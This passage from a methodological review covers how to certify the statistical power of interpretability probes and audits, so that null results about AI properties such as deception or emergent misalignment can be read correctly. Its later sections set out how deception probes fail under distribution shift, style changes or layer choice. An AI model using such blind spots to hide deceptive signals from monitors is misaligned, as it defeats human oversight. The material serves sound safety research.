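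Each replicate had 10,000 examples. The study used 5,000 to model how routing values depend on outputs and the other 5,000 for a permutation test with a linear probe. To pass the gate, the test had to detect a planted signal of 0.010 nats in at least 80% of 200 replicates in each of the two settings. It detected the signal in all 200 in both.

An interval would not have changed that decision, because 200 detections in 200 have an exact lower bound of 0.985. The counts at weaker signals show where it could matter:

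| Signal (nats) | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections in 200, first setting | 4 | 14 | 32 | 86 | 191 | 200 |
| Detections in 200, second setting | 1 | 25 | 51 | 129 | 200 | 200 |

Testing effect sizes from largest to smallest would extend the certificate to 0.005 nats in both settings and stop at 0.002. However, when detections must also beat random noise, as the study requires, the second setting has 162 detections at 0.005 nats, or 81% of replicates. That would pass a gate on the estimate alone but not one on the exact lower bound, which is 0.76. With 200 replicates, a pipeline whose true power is 0.77 would pass a gate on the estimate about 18% of the time.

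The choice of 0.010 nats may matter more than the missing interval. Where the study found evidence on real labels, the average contrasts were between 0.0012 and 0.0054 nats. According to the study, these contrasts and the planted signals are different quantities, though both are measured in nats, so the gate doesn't establish how often the test would find effects like the real ones.

The researchers also had older power curves that covered non-linear probes and other sample sizes. They set these aside because they had fitted the model of the routing values on half of the examples and then run the test on all of them. The final test uses separate examples for fitting and testing, so the older curves describe a different procedure.

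### Criteria with several parts

Another criterion in the study required a probe with the real routing values to beat three alternatives: a probe without routing values, one with routing values shuffled between examples, and one with random noise. An early benchmark recorded how often each comparison succeeded but not how often all three succeeded in the same replicate. These separate rates only bound the power of the complete criterion:

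p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 ≤ joint power ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. If three comparisons each have a power of 0.9, each fails in 10% of replicates. The joint power is 0.7 if the failures never coincide, because 30% of replicates then contain a failure. It is 0.73 if the failures are independent and 0.9 if they always coincide. Three comparisons that each meet a 0.80 target could have a joint power as low as 0.4.

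With 10,000 examples, the upper limit in the study first reached 0.80 at about 0.003 nats for eight routing values and 0.005 nats for 22. The criterion's true minimum detectable effect is at least this large in each case and could be much larger.

A certificate has to rely on the lower limit of the confidence interval. Guaranteeing a joint power of 0.80 from separate rates would require a power of about 0.933 for each comparison, before allowing for error in the estimates. It is much easier to record whether each replicate passes the complete criterion and calculate one interval from the number that pass. The study therefore stored the outcome of every comparison in every replicate in a later benchmark.

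The same advice applies to rules that require success in several training runs of a model. If three runs are independent, at least two succeed 97% of the time when each has a power of 0.9, but only 35% of the time when each has a power of 0.4. Real runs may share test data and contain effects of different sizes, so replicates should apply the multi-run rule too.

### A sensitivity check on masked introspection

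*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found that language models couldn't report whether the researchers had altered their internal computation. This null result would be uninteresting if the alterations left no trace in the activations or if the scoring couldn't recognise a correct report, so the study checked both possibilities.

The linear probes described earlier found the trace in two models. Their accuracy exceeded chance by 0.458 and 0.250, well above the 95th percentile of 0.125 for probes refit on shuffled labels. None of the 200 shuffled refits matched the real margins.

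These two detections don't provide a detection rate. Concluding that the trace exists doesn't require one, because power matters mainly for interpreting a null result. It would matter if someone used the same probe on another model and found nothing. If the shuffled margins are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.076, and a true margin has to be about 0.19 for 80% power. A model with a true margin of 0.10 would give a null result more than 60% of the time.

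The highest shuffled score is a poor threshold, as noted earlier, because it tends to rise with the number of refits. Under the same approximation, the highest margin would average about 0.21 over 200 refits and 0.26 over 2,000, so the weaker model's margin of 0.250 would typically pass the first threshold and fail the second.

The researchers checked the scoring with their fine-tuned Qwen model, whose perfect results on 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs gave an AUROC of about 1.0 and a d′ of 5.15. d′ is Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H and F are the shares of altered and unaltered runs, respectively, in which the model reports a change. With no errors, d′ would be infinite, but counting half an error in each set of 100 gives 5.15.

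This model correctly reported all 100 altered runs, so the exact method gives a lower bound of 0.97 on its hit rate. The bound doesn't apply to the power of the whole study, because all 100 reports come from one trained model. That model's ability to report changes is also nearly perfect, which makes it much easier to detect than a weak ability.

### Separate guarantees in a contamination audit

The "probes" in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* are loss-based scores rather than classifiers of activations, but certifying their power raises the same problems.

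The paper sets three error rates at 0.05 and keeps them separate:

- **Test size** is the chance that the test reports contamination in a clean benchmark.
- **Certificate error** is the chance that a lower bound on the share of contaminated items exceeds the true share.
- **Calibration error** is the chance that a lower bound on how well the score separates seen items from unseen ones is too high.

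A "certificate" in this paper concerns the amount of contamination, not the power of a test. The chance of missing real contamination is separate from the three rates, and the paper sets a power target of 0.80 for it. A conclusion that depends on all three guarantees could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

With 512 audited items, the lower bound on contamination never rose above zero in any of the six main settings. The bound was valid but useless, since it could not overstate contamination or show that any existed. The paper estimates that certifying a contaminated share of 10% to 20% would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items per group.

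The paper defines the smallest detectable share of contaminated items as the smallest share at which the lower end of the interval on power exceeds 0.80 and the upper end of the interval on the false positive rate is at most 0.07. The second condition excludes tests that reject too often, but it requires many replicates. With 500 clean replicates and Wilson intervals, a test can reject at most 23 times and still meet it. A test with a true false positive rate of exactly 5% would stay within that limit only about 39% of the time.

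### Why a planning formula is not a certificate

The contamination paper also shows how badly a standard sample-size formula can fail. If a fraction a of items is contaminated, the formula for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power is:

m = [(1.645 + 0.842) / (a · e)]²

Here m is the number of items to audit, and e is the difference between the mean scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The paper adjusted m for a limited set of clean reference items and then measured the power with simulated audits. In all nine settings that passed its validity checks, power was below the target, ranging from 0.01 to 0.74, and every 95% interval excluded 0.80. The paper suggests that the normal approximation was inaccurate at the small sample sizes the formula gave, although it didn't isolate the cause.

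The paper's alternative is to simulate the test that the auditors will actually use. It chooses a sample size in two stages:

1. On one part of the calibration data, resample the items 30 times and simulate 60 audits per resample at each candidate size. Choose the smallest size at which the 10th percentile of the 30 power estimates is at least 0.80.
2. On an untouched part, simulate 300 audits at that size, at 1.5 times that size and at twice that size. Accept the smallest one whose lower confidence bound exceeds 0.80, after correcting for three attempts.

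The second stage is a certification rule. It uses new data because a size chosen for its good results tends to look better than it is.

For GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, the formula recommended 31 items, which gave a power of 0.69. The simulations recommended 104 items, which gave a power of 0.92, although about 52 would have been enough. In the eight settings where the simulations recommended a size, power on separate data ranged from 0.785 to 0.92. In the ninth setting, the simulations never reached the target, so they produced no recommendation. The formula recommended 22 items there, which gave a power of 0.01.

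In two of the eight settings, the measured power was slightly below 0.80, though its interval included the target. The paper acknowledges that its bound covers error from the simulations but not the uncertainty from having only one set of calibration items. The same problem arises with linear probes if 200 replicates all reuse one collection of activations. They measure power only for those activations, and running 2,000 wouldn't show how power would change with a new sample of prompts. To estimate that variation, researchers can resample whole item families and repeat the power calculation, as the first stage does.

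### Is 0.80 high enough?

The customary power target of 0.80 is usually traced to the psychologist Jacob Cohen. He reasoned that a false positive was about four times as serious as a miss, so a 5% false positive rate could be paired with a 20% miss rate. He encouraged researchers to choose another value when they had a substantive reason.

In a safety audit, a miss is often worse than a false positive, because a false positive may take a developer a few weeks to investigate, while a miss may lead to the removal of a necessary safeguard.

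Suppose a developer will relax a safeguard after a null result. Let L be the cost of relaxing it when the effect is real, divided by the cost of keeping it when the effect is absent. With a prior probability π and a false positive rate α, relaxing the safeguard is worthwhile only if:

L < (1 − π)(1 − α) / [π(1 − power)]

With α = 0.05, the highest acceptable values of L are:

| Power | Prior probability 0.5 | Prior probability 0.1 |
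|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.75 | 43 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 86 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 171 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 855 |

If the effect is as likely as not before the test, and missing it is ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, even a power of 0.90 is slightly too low. If the effect is unlikely before the test, 0.80 may be enough for the same decision. These figures assume that the developer has no other evidence and that the planted effect resembles the real one.

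Auditing many properties is another reason to set a higher power target. If ten separate effects are real and the tests are independent, probes with a power of 0.80 will miss at least one effect 89% of the time. Probes with a power of 0.95 will still miss at least one 40% of the time.

A power target of 0.80 is less lenient than it looks, because it applies to the smallest effect that researchers want to certify, and they will miss larger effects less often. The confidence bound also makes certification more likely for pipelines whose power is well above the target. A higher target would also require more data, since raising power from 0.80 to 0.95 at the same effect size takes about 75% more held-out examples for a probe that is already fitted.

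Researchers could also meet a higher target by planting a larger effect. With 4,000 training examples, the running example has a power of 0.80 at δ = 0.9 and 0.95 at about δ = 1.05. A certificate for the larger effect sounds more reassuring, but the same pipeline still misses the smaller effect one time in five. Reporting detection rates for several effect sizes prevents this confusion.

When false alarms do little harm, a more lenient test may be the better solution. In the running example, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 10% increases the power at δ = 1 from 0.91 to 0.96 without new data. The researchers would have to make this change before looking at the real result, then rerun the replicates with the new threshold.

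A default target of 0.80 is therefore hard to defend when a miss would be dangerous. A target of 0.95 is more reasonable if the effect is plausible and the null result would justify removing a safeguard. With 200 replicates, a target of 0.95 requires 196 detections and a target of 0.90 requires 188. The running example has 183 detections, so it meets neither target.

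## Interpreting and reporting the real result

Once researchers have measured their pipeline's power, they run the pipeline on the real labels. What they can claim depends on whether the pipeline passed certification and whether the real result is null or positive. If the result is null, they also need an interval that shows how large an effect is still consistent with the data.

### What each outcome supports

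| | Null result | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Evidence against signals at least as large and as easy to read as the planted one | Evidence of a linear signal in the activations |
| Not certified | Inconclusive about signals of that size | Evidence of a linear signal, but its estimated size is probably too high |

In the running example with 4,000 training examples, the power at δ = 1 is 0.91 and the false positive rate is 0.05. A null result is therefore about 11 times as likely without the effect as with it, which lowers a 50% prior probability of the effect to about 9%. This conclusion doesn't extend to δ = 0.5, where the power is only 0.21.

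Researchers should report an uncertified null as inconclusive. With 400 training examples, the power at δ = 1 is 0.28, so the test gives a null 72% of the time when the effect is there and 95% of the time when it isn't. If nobody has measured the power, readers can't tell whether the pipeline was this weak. "We found no sign of deception" would be accurate either way, but many readers would take it to mean there was none.

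Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, handle a null of this kind well. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, would lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. On areas of physics it hadn't been trained on, the probe had an AUROC of 0.750, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.368. They conclude that generalisation to new areas "is not established", which leaves open whether a larger study would find it.

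A positive result can be valid without a power certificate. It is valid if the test rarely rejects when there is no effect, and researchers can check this without knowing the power. Hai and Li, for example, report a result as positive only if it passes a test that they calibrated by running their whole pipeline on pure noise. An inflated false positive rate undermines a positive result regardless of power, as happened in Braun's contamination audits.

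Low power still makes a valid positive less convincing. Suppose a sceptic gives the effect a 10% chance. A positive result raises that to 67% if the power is 0.91, but only to 38% if the power is 0.28. Low power also makes detected effects look larger than they are. With 400 training examples and δ = 1, the fitted probe's AUROC averages 0.54, but the test rejects the null only when the AUROC is above 0.567. The positive results therefore average 0.59, about twice as far from chance as the true average. With 4,000 training examples, the positive results average 0.63, close to the true figure of 0.62.

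A positive result can also be too small to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading bad training data over four subjects shifted a model towards misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging four separately trained versions did. The interval, 9.3 to 16.0, excludes zero, but the minimum effect that would matter had been set beforehand at 47.3 nats.

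### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test checks whether an effect is small. Researchers choose a band around zero that contains every effect too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect lies outside this band, and a small, noisy study usually can't reject it. Pawel and colleagues describe the standard rule, which lets researchers claim equivalence, with a 5% error rate, if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band. The interval can be 90% rather than 95% because it leaves 5% at each end, and the true effect can be beyond only one edge of the band.

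A successful test supports the claim that any effect is smaller than the edge of the band, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

Pawel and colleagues applied equivalence testing to 15 null results that a large project had tried to replicate in cancer biology. The project counted a replication as successful if both the original result and the replication were non-significant, and 11 met that rule. Only four pairs showed equivalence in both studies, even with a generous band of 0.74 standard deviations on either side of zero. Reaching 11 would have required a band of more than two standard deviations, which would treat very large effects as absent.

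Defining the band directly in AUROC is risky for a probe. Suppose researchers treat any AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 as equivalent to chance. With 400 training examples, a signal with δ = 1 gives an average AUROC of 0.54, so with a large enough held-out set they would usually conclude that the signal is negligible, even though the best linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.76. Under this rule, training the probe on less data makes it easier to claim absence.

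Researchers can avoid this by choosing the band in units of separation and converting it into the AUROC that their pipeline would reach. In the running example with 4,000 training examples, a limit of δ = 1 corresponds to a probe AUROC of 0.62. Usually only this upper limit matters, because a signal should push the AUROC above 0.5.

Researchers also need to choose the band before seeing the result. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of models that use software tools, compares two versions of its estimates. A reviewer suggested a band of ±7 percentage points after the researchers had seen the main results. All five intervals fell inside it, even after the researchers widened them to 98% to account for the five comparisons. *PRISM* still labels the analysis exploratory, because nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

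*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a band by reporting the narrowest one that its data support:

narrowest band = estimate − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

This applies when the estimated AUROC is at or above 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC of the models' reports was about 0.5007, and the narrowest band extended less than 0.15 percentage points either side of 0.5. Readers can compare that margin with the effect size they think matters.

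The bound implies a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, much smaller than the roughly 0.39 expected from 11,216 pairs of independent, untied scores. Constant answers probably explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, which fixes its AUROC at 0.5 with no sampling error. Yet the model's confidence in those answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The bound therefore applies to the models' yes-or-no answers and doesn't limit the information in their other outputs or activations.

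### Certificates, intervals and Bayes factors

A power certificate describes a design, so researchers can issue it before they see the real result, and the probe's score doesn't change it. An equivalence test and a Bayes factor both use the score. The difference can be large, as the table shows for four possible null results of the running example with 4,000 training examples, all from the same certified pipeline.

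| Observed AUROC | 95% interval | Largest δ inside the interval | Bayes factor for no effect against δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.79 | 91 |
| 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.89 | 21 |
| 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.99 | 4.8 |
| 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.64 | 1.08 | 1.1 |

Neither an AUROC of 0.50 nor one of 0.56 is significant, but 0.50 is strong evidence against an effect of δ = 1, while 0.56 is no evidence at all. The figure of 11 given earlier applies when the reader knows only that the result was null. Reporting only "certified, null" therefore omits useful information.

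A Bayes factor also depends heavily on the effect that researchers compare with zero. For an observed AUROC of 0.52, the Bayes factor against δ = 1 is 21, but against δ = 0.5 it is 0.94, which favours neither hypothesis. Pawel and colleagues call choosing this effect the main challenge of the method, and recommend that subject experts choose it before collecting data. In practice, researchers usually spread the alternative over a range of plausible effects instead of picking one.

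Bayes factors and equivalence tests can disagree about the same data. In one of the cancer studies, the Bayes factors for no effect were 5 in the original and 4.1 in the replication, and both count as substantial evidence. The equivalence test gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, so the original narrowly failed and the replication passed.

A certificate is still needed alongside the interval, because the interval can't show whether the pipeline works. The faulty probe described earlier, which gives every input the same score, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and an interval with no width. It therefore passes an equivalence test with any band, but it would fail certification.

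High power also makes a useful bound more likely. In the running example, the test detects an effect of δ = 1 in 91% of studies. By symmetry, if there is no effect, the upper end of the 90% interval is below the AUROC for δ = 1 in about 91% of studies.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers are sometimes tempted to calculate power again, using the effect they have just observed as the true effect. The result is known as observed power, and it adds nothing to the p-value. Let z be the distance of the observed AUROC above 0.5, in units of σ₀. For a one-sided test at the 5% level:

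p = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = Φ(z − 1.645)

Observed power and the p-value both depend only on z, so you can calculate either from the other. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 0.50, and every null result has an observed power below that, so reporting that a null result had low observed power only restates that it was null.

Using high observed power to argue that an effect is absent is worse, because higher observed power goes with weaker evidence of absence. In the table above, an AUROC of 0.52 has an observed power of 0.12 and is strong evidence against δ = 1, while an AUROC of 0.56 has an observed power of 0.43 and is no evidence against it.

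A power figure is useful only for an effect chosen independently of the result, and Pawel and colleagues stress that readers need to know which effect that was. Researchers can recalculate power after the study if they had fewer examples or more noise than planned, as long as they keep the effect size they chose in advance.

### The running example's final result

Suppose the real study has 4,000 training examples and gives an AUROC of 0.52. The standard deviation is 0.041, so the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.60. The p-value is 0.31, so the result is null.

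It would be a mistake to read the interval as showing that the activations separate the classes with an AUROC of at most 0.60. The interval limits the performance of this fitted probe, whose direction contains noise from the training data. The fitting formula gives the signal that would produce a probe AUROC of 0.60:

1. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to an effective separation of √2 × 0.253, or 0.358.
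2. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 training examples, 4d/N is 4.096, so δ² / √(δ² + 4.096) must equal 0.358.
3. Solving this gives δ = 0.89.
4. The best linear AUROC is Φ(0.89/√2), or about 0.74.

The data are therefore compatible with a signal that would give an ideal linear probe an AUROC of 0.74. If the study had used 400 training examples and got the same score and interval, the limits would be δ = 1.54 and an AUROC of 0.86.

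This calculation assumes that the activation dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Researchers can check it on the actual activations by counting how many of the stored replicates at each planted size scored 0.52 or lower. About 19 in 200 should do so at δ = 0.75, five at δ = 0.89 and one at δ = 1. The largest size at which at least 2.5% of replicates score that low is an approximate upper limit on the size of signals like the planted one.

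The researchers could then write:

> The probe did not detect the property (AUROC 0.52, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.60). The same pipeline detected a planted linear signal with a separation of one standard deviation in 183 of 200 reruns (95% interval for power 0.87 to 0.95). The result is evidence against a signal of that size and form at this layer and token position. It does not rule out weaker signals, including some that an ideal linear probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.74.

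With 400 training examples, the right report would be much shorter:

> The test was inconclusive, because the pipeline detected a planted signal of the chosen size in only 56 of 200 reruns.

### When the number of independent examples changes the conclusion

A bounded absence can depend on how researchers count their examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports one that disappears after a recount. The study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In one experiment, researchers tried to edit the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct so that it would lose this broad tendency but still be able to write a bad character on request.

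The study uses "probe" for both a test item (a prompt with two fixed continuations) and the editing experiment itself. Neither is a linear classifier. Each item's score is the log-probability of the worse continuation minus that of the better one.

In the simulations mentioned earlier, the study checked that:

- the statistic still varied when the number of dimensions was large
- the test rejected at about its nominal rate when there was no effect
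- the test detected the planted effect
- the statistic increased with the size of the planted effect

The last check, for monotonicity, is especially relevant to a bounded absence, because a statistic that doesn't track the size of an effect can't put a limit on it. One simulation led the researchers to change their design. They modelled the scores of an AI judge that used only about ten different values and found that the share of answers below a cutoff was fragile, so they made the average score their main measure. However, none of the six listed simulations covered the measure used in the editing experiment.

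That measure, selectivity, is the drop in the broad misalignment score minus the drop in the score for writing bad characters. A successful edit would make it clearly positive. The broad misalignment score dropped by 0.233 nats and the bad-character score by 0.460 nats, so selectivity was −0.227 nats, with a permutation p-value of 0.43. In standard deviations, the 95% interval ran from −0.334σ to 0.139σ. The study could claim a bounded absence because this interval was inside the ±0.4σ band it had fixed in advance and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335σ.

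The claim depended on treating every item as independent. The 195 items for broad misalignment came from 75 prompts, and the 120 items for bad characters came from 24 texts, each with five framings. Everywhere else, the study treats the prompt as the independent unit. When this claim was reanalyzed that way, selectivity was still negative and not significant, but the interval extended beyond the band and the minimum detectable effect rose above 0.4σ. The study withdrew the bound and kept only the failure to find an effect.

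By a rough calculation, if items from the same prompt add no independent information, recounting the 195 items as 75 prompts raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.335σ to about 0.43σ. Reducing the 120 other items to 24 as well raises it to about 0.68σ. These are worst cases, since related items usually add some information.

The weaker conclusion appears in the paper's main text and statistical appendix, but a table in another appendix still presents the original figures as an equivalence result. Anyone who cites only that table will repeat the withdrawn equivalence claim.

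The lower end of the interval extended past the band, toward values where the edit damages the writing of bad characters more than it reduces misalignment. A developer looking for a defence would care mainly about the upper end, so a one-sided band could have been sensible. But adopting one after seeing the result would have the same weakness as the band in *PRISM*.

The study also made control edits, which showed that its scores could change. For example, removing a direction linked to writing bad characters lowered the score for writing bad characters by 0.799 nats and the broad score by only 0.048. But both controls with a meaningful direction had negative selectivity, so they didn't show that the experiment would detect an edit that worked as a defence.

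### Two predictors with similar scores

The same reasoning applies when researchers compare a probe with another method. Mishra and colleagues compared theirs with a predictor that needs much less compute and is based on token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. On 135 groups of physics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760 and the entropy predictor 0.727, a difference of +0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to +0.141).

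The interval allows the probe to be anywhere from 0.07 worse to 0.14 better than the predictor that doesn't use activations, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good. Readers could easily conclude that they are, because the abstract says the probe performs "on par" with the predictor. An advantage of 0.14 could easily justify the extra work of reading activations. An equivalence test would succeed only with a band of more than 0.12 in either direction. The limitations section is more careful, stating that the sample is too small to resolve differences of 0.03 to 0.05.

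The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.055, so the comparison had 80% power only for differences of about 0.15 or more. Detecting a true difference of 0.033 with that power would take roughly 2,900 groups of problems. It would be more accurate to say that the study couldn't determine which predictor was better. The probe's score is also the best across 28 layers, so the observed difference may be slightly too favourable to the probe.

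### Reporting checklist

A reader needs nine pieces of information to judge a certified result. The table gives them for the running example, assuming that the test rejected the null hypothesis in 10 of 200 replicates with no planted effect.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Planted signal | The same linear shift in every positive example, at one layer and token position |
| Size and units | δ = 1 within-class standard deviation, equivalent to a best linear AUROC of 0.76 |
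| Pipeline | Mean-difference probe with 4,096 dimensions, 4,000 training examples and 100 held-out examples per class; one-sided permutation test at the 5% level |
| Replicates | 200, each with new labels, a new direction and a new split |
| Detections | 183 |
| Interval for power | 0.87 to 0.95 (95%), against a target of 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Real estimate and interval | AUROC 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.60 |
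| Scope of the claim | Evidence against linear signals of this form with δ of at least 1, at this layer and token position |

Researchers should also state when they chose the size of the planted effect and the power target, and which unit they counted as independent. Reporting detection rates for smaller planted effects is also useful, because readers may care about a smaller effect than the researchers did.

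## When a certified probe can still miss the real effect

The main objection to power certification is that it measures a probe's power to detect the planted signal, not the real one. The model may encode the property non-linearly, spread it over many directions, hold it at another layer or token, show it in only a few examples, or represent it differently in new data. In each case, the probe may miss the real signal even if it reliably finds the planted one.

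Collecting more data does little to answer this objection. Take a reader who gives even odds that an effect exists, and let q be the probability that the real effect, if it exists, is as easy to find as the planted one. If it isn't, assume that the probe rejects the null hypothesis only 5% of the time. After a null result, the probability that the effect exists is:

| q | Certified power 0.91 | Certified power 0.99 |
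|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

After a null result, a reader who is only half sure that the planted signal resembles the real one should still give the real effect a probability of about a third. Raising the certified power from 0.91 to 0.99 barely changes this, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the two signals are alike.

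### Planting several kinds of signal

Defenders of certification can reply that researchers should plant several kinds of signal, add cases where they already know the effect is present, and limit the claim to what they tested. The running example shows why one kind isn't enough. With 4,000 training examples, its power at δ = 1 is 0.91. Other signals with shifts of the same size give very different results:

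| Signal | Power |
|---|---|
| The same shift in every positive example | 0.91 |
| The same, but the direction in the new data is 60° from the training direction | 0.45 |
| A shift in half of the positive examples | 0.21 |
| A shift along one of four directions, chosen at random for each example | 0.21 |
| A shift forwards or backwards at random | 0.05 |
| The same shift in every example, but reversed in the new data | Almost 0 |

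A linear probe always has a power of about 0.05 against signals that leave the class means equal, so no certificate for it can cover every signal of a given size. Researchers can add a neural-network probe to look for such signals, but that probe needs its own certificate. Because it has more weights to fit, it may find a simple linear signal less often than the linear probe does.

Even when researchers plant several kinds of signal, they can plant only the kinds they think of. Evidence about real representations helps them choose. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained logistic regression probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, to separate honest answers from deceptive ones requested by a system prompt. On factual questions like those in the training data, the AUROC was at least 0.998. With only the principal component with the greatest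 variance, it fell to between 0.61 and 0.80. With five components, it recovered to between 0.91 and 0.99.

Kumar's logistic regression on fifty components scores activations along one direction and reached at least 0.994, so the result doesn't establish his conclusion that deception is not a single direction. That direction differs from the first principal component. A pipeline that kept only the first component could therefore pass certification with a signal planted along that component, yet lose much of the real one. Kumar also found that no component of the difference between honest and deceptive activations exceeded a permutation null. Someone who tested components one at a time would have reported a null for a property that the full probe detects almost perfectly.

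The probes did much worse on other kinds of deception. When Kumar trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. The lowest value came from the largest model, with a probe trained on instructed lies about facts and tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Reversing the sign of that probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.853, so the scores do distinguish honest from deceptive answers, but a one-sided test would still return a null. The choice of layer doesn't explain the poor transfer, because retraining at the layer that worked best for the new dataset slightly lowered the average AUROC in both models that Kumar checked.

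Unusual writing styles caused a similar failure, reducing the 27-billion-parameter model's probe to chance level. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probe's mean AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. The model's activations had contained the information, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probe to find it.

Repeatedly splitting one dataset can't reveal this problem. Researchers can plant a signal in two datasets, train on one and test on the other, but they have to assume how far the signal's direction rotates between them. In the running example, power ranges from 0.91 to almost 0 depending on that assumption.

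The signal's location is just as hard to predict. Kumar's estimates of the best layer ranged from 18% to 65% of the way through the network, depending on model size, and each 95% interval covered most of the layers. A null result from one layer, such as the middle layer that Hai and Li use in most of their experiments, leaves the other layers untested.

### Failures that look like absence

Reblitz-Richardson gives the most detailed account of misleading null results, drawn from a research programme on how language models represent morality and what leads them to refuse requests. The programme used geometric measurements and edits to activations instead of trained probes, but several of its lessons apply to null results more generally.

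As mentioned earlier, directions known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's decision token, below the random-direction threshold of 0.557. The cause was the small number of directions in which activations vary at that token. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here λ is the variance along each principal axis. PR equals the number of axes when all have equal variance and is close to 1 when one dominates. PR was 14.7 at the decision token, compared with about 40 for activations averaged over the text of the request. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions typically has √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length inside a three-dimensional subspace. The known moral directions scored about the same, so the measurement couldn't separate them from random ones.

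A trained probe wouldn't necessarily fail at such a low-PR token, because fewer effective dimensions can make a direction easier to learn. Checking how known cases score is still useful for probes, and Reblitz-Richardson warns against replacing this check with a PR cutoff. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision token also had a low PR, yet the known directions scored 0.53, above the random threshold of 0.48.

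The random baseline can also be too high for a real effect to exceed. One activation dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and one held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that matched the covariance of the activations, so nearly all of them pointed along the dominant dimension in each model. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between random directions was 0.26 in OLMo, 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, where two related directions would have had to be almost identical to stand out.

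Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. But rescaling can also flatten real structure, and its results sometimes disagreed with those from deleting the largest dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal direction lay in the moral subspace. The score was 0.20 after rescaling, above controls at 0.10, but 0.21 after deletion, below controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson treats such a conflict as a reason to measure at another token or with another prompt format.

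A permutation test that refits the probe avoids this failure because it doesn't use random directions, but a test with planted effects may still have the problem. If researchers draw their planting directions from the covariance of Qwen's activations, all 200 replicates will test nearly the same direction.

Another failure arose because the outcome was already near its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between prompts that differed in whether the request was harmful, and measured the change in refusal. The changes were consistent in OLMo but erratic in Llama, with a median of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same copying changed Llama's moral judgements consistently, so the intervention itself worked. But Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusals could hardly increase.

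A saturated outcome also made refusals in GPT-OSS-20B falsely appear permanent. Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with text suggesting that a harmful request was acceptable, and none of seven refusals changed. In a later test with texts of graded strength, the strong version changed six of ten. If the true rate in the first test had been 60%, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of seven failures in a row, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The first text was probably too weak to overcome a firm refusal, and a power calculation for a strong text would not have applied to it.

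Researchers should also calculate power before running an experiment. After the erratic Llama results, Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating the experiment with more prompts. The saved results gave a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9 for the main comparison, and no feasible number of prompts would have narrowed it enough, because the comparison involved dividing by a change in refusal that was close to zero. The calculation took an afternoon and prevented a useless run. Similarly, if no feasible sample lets a probe reach the power target, researchers have to change the measurement.

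The result also depended on the layer. Removing harmful content from the activations lowered Llama's refusal by 0.11 to 0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, apparently because refusal was already determined by then. A researcher who tested only layer 16 could have concluded that the harmful content had no effect on refusal.

All of this evidence comes from one research programme on four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the account includes only failures someone caught, so it can't show how many the checks missed. One error reached a published paper, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the scale of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2. The calibration checks missed the mistake, and someone found it in a fresh reading of the results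 after publication.

### How realistic are trained-in traits?

Training a trait into a model produces the planted effect most like a natural one, but it can also make the trait unusually easy to find. Researchers call a model trained this way a model organism.

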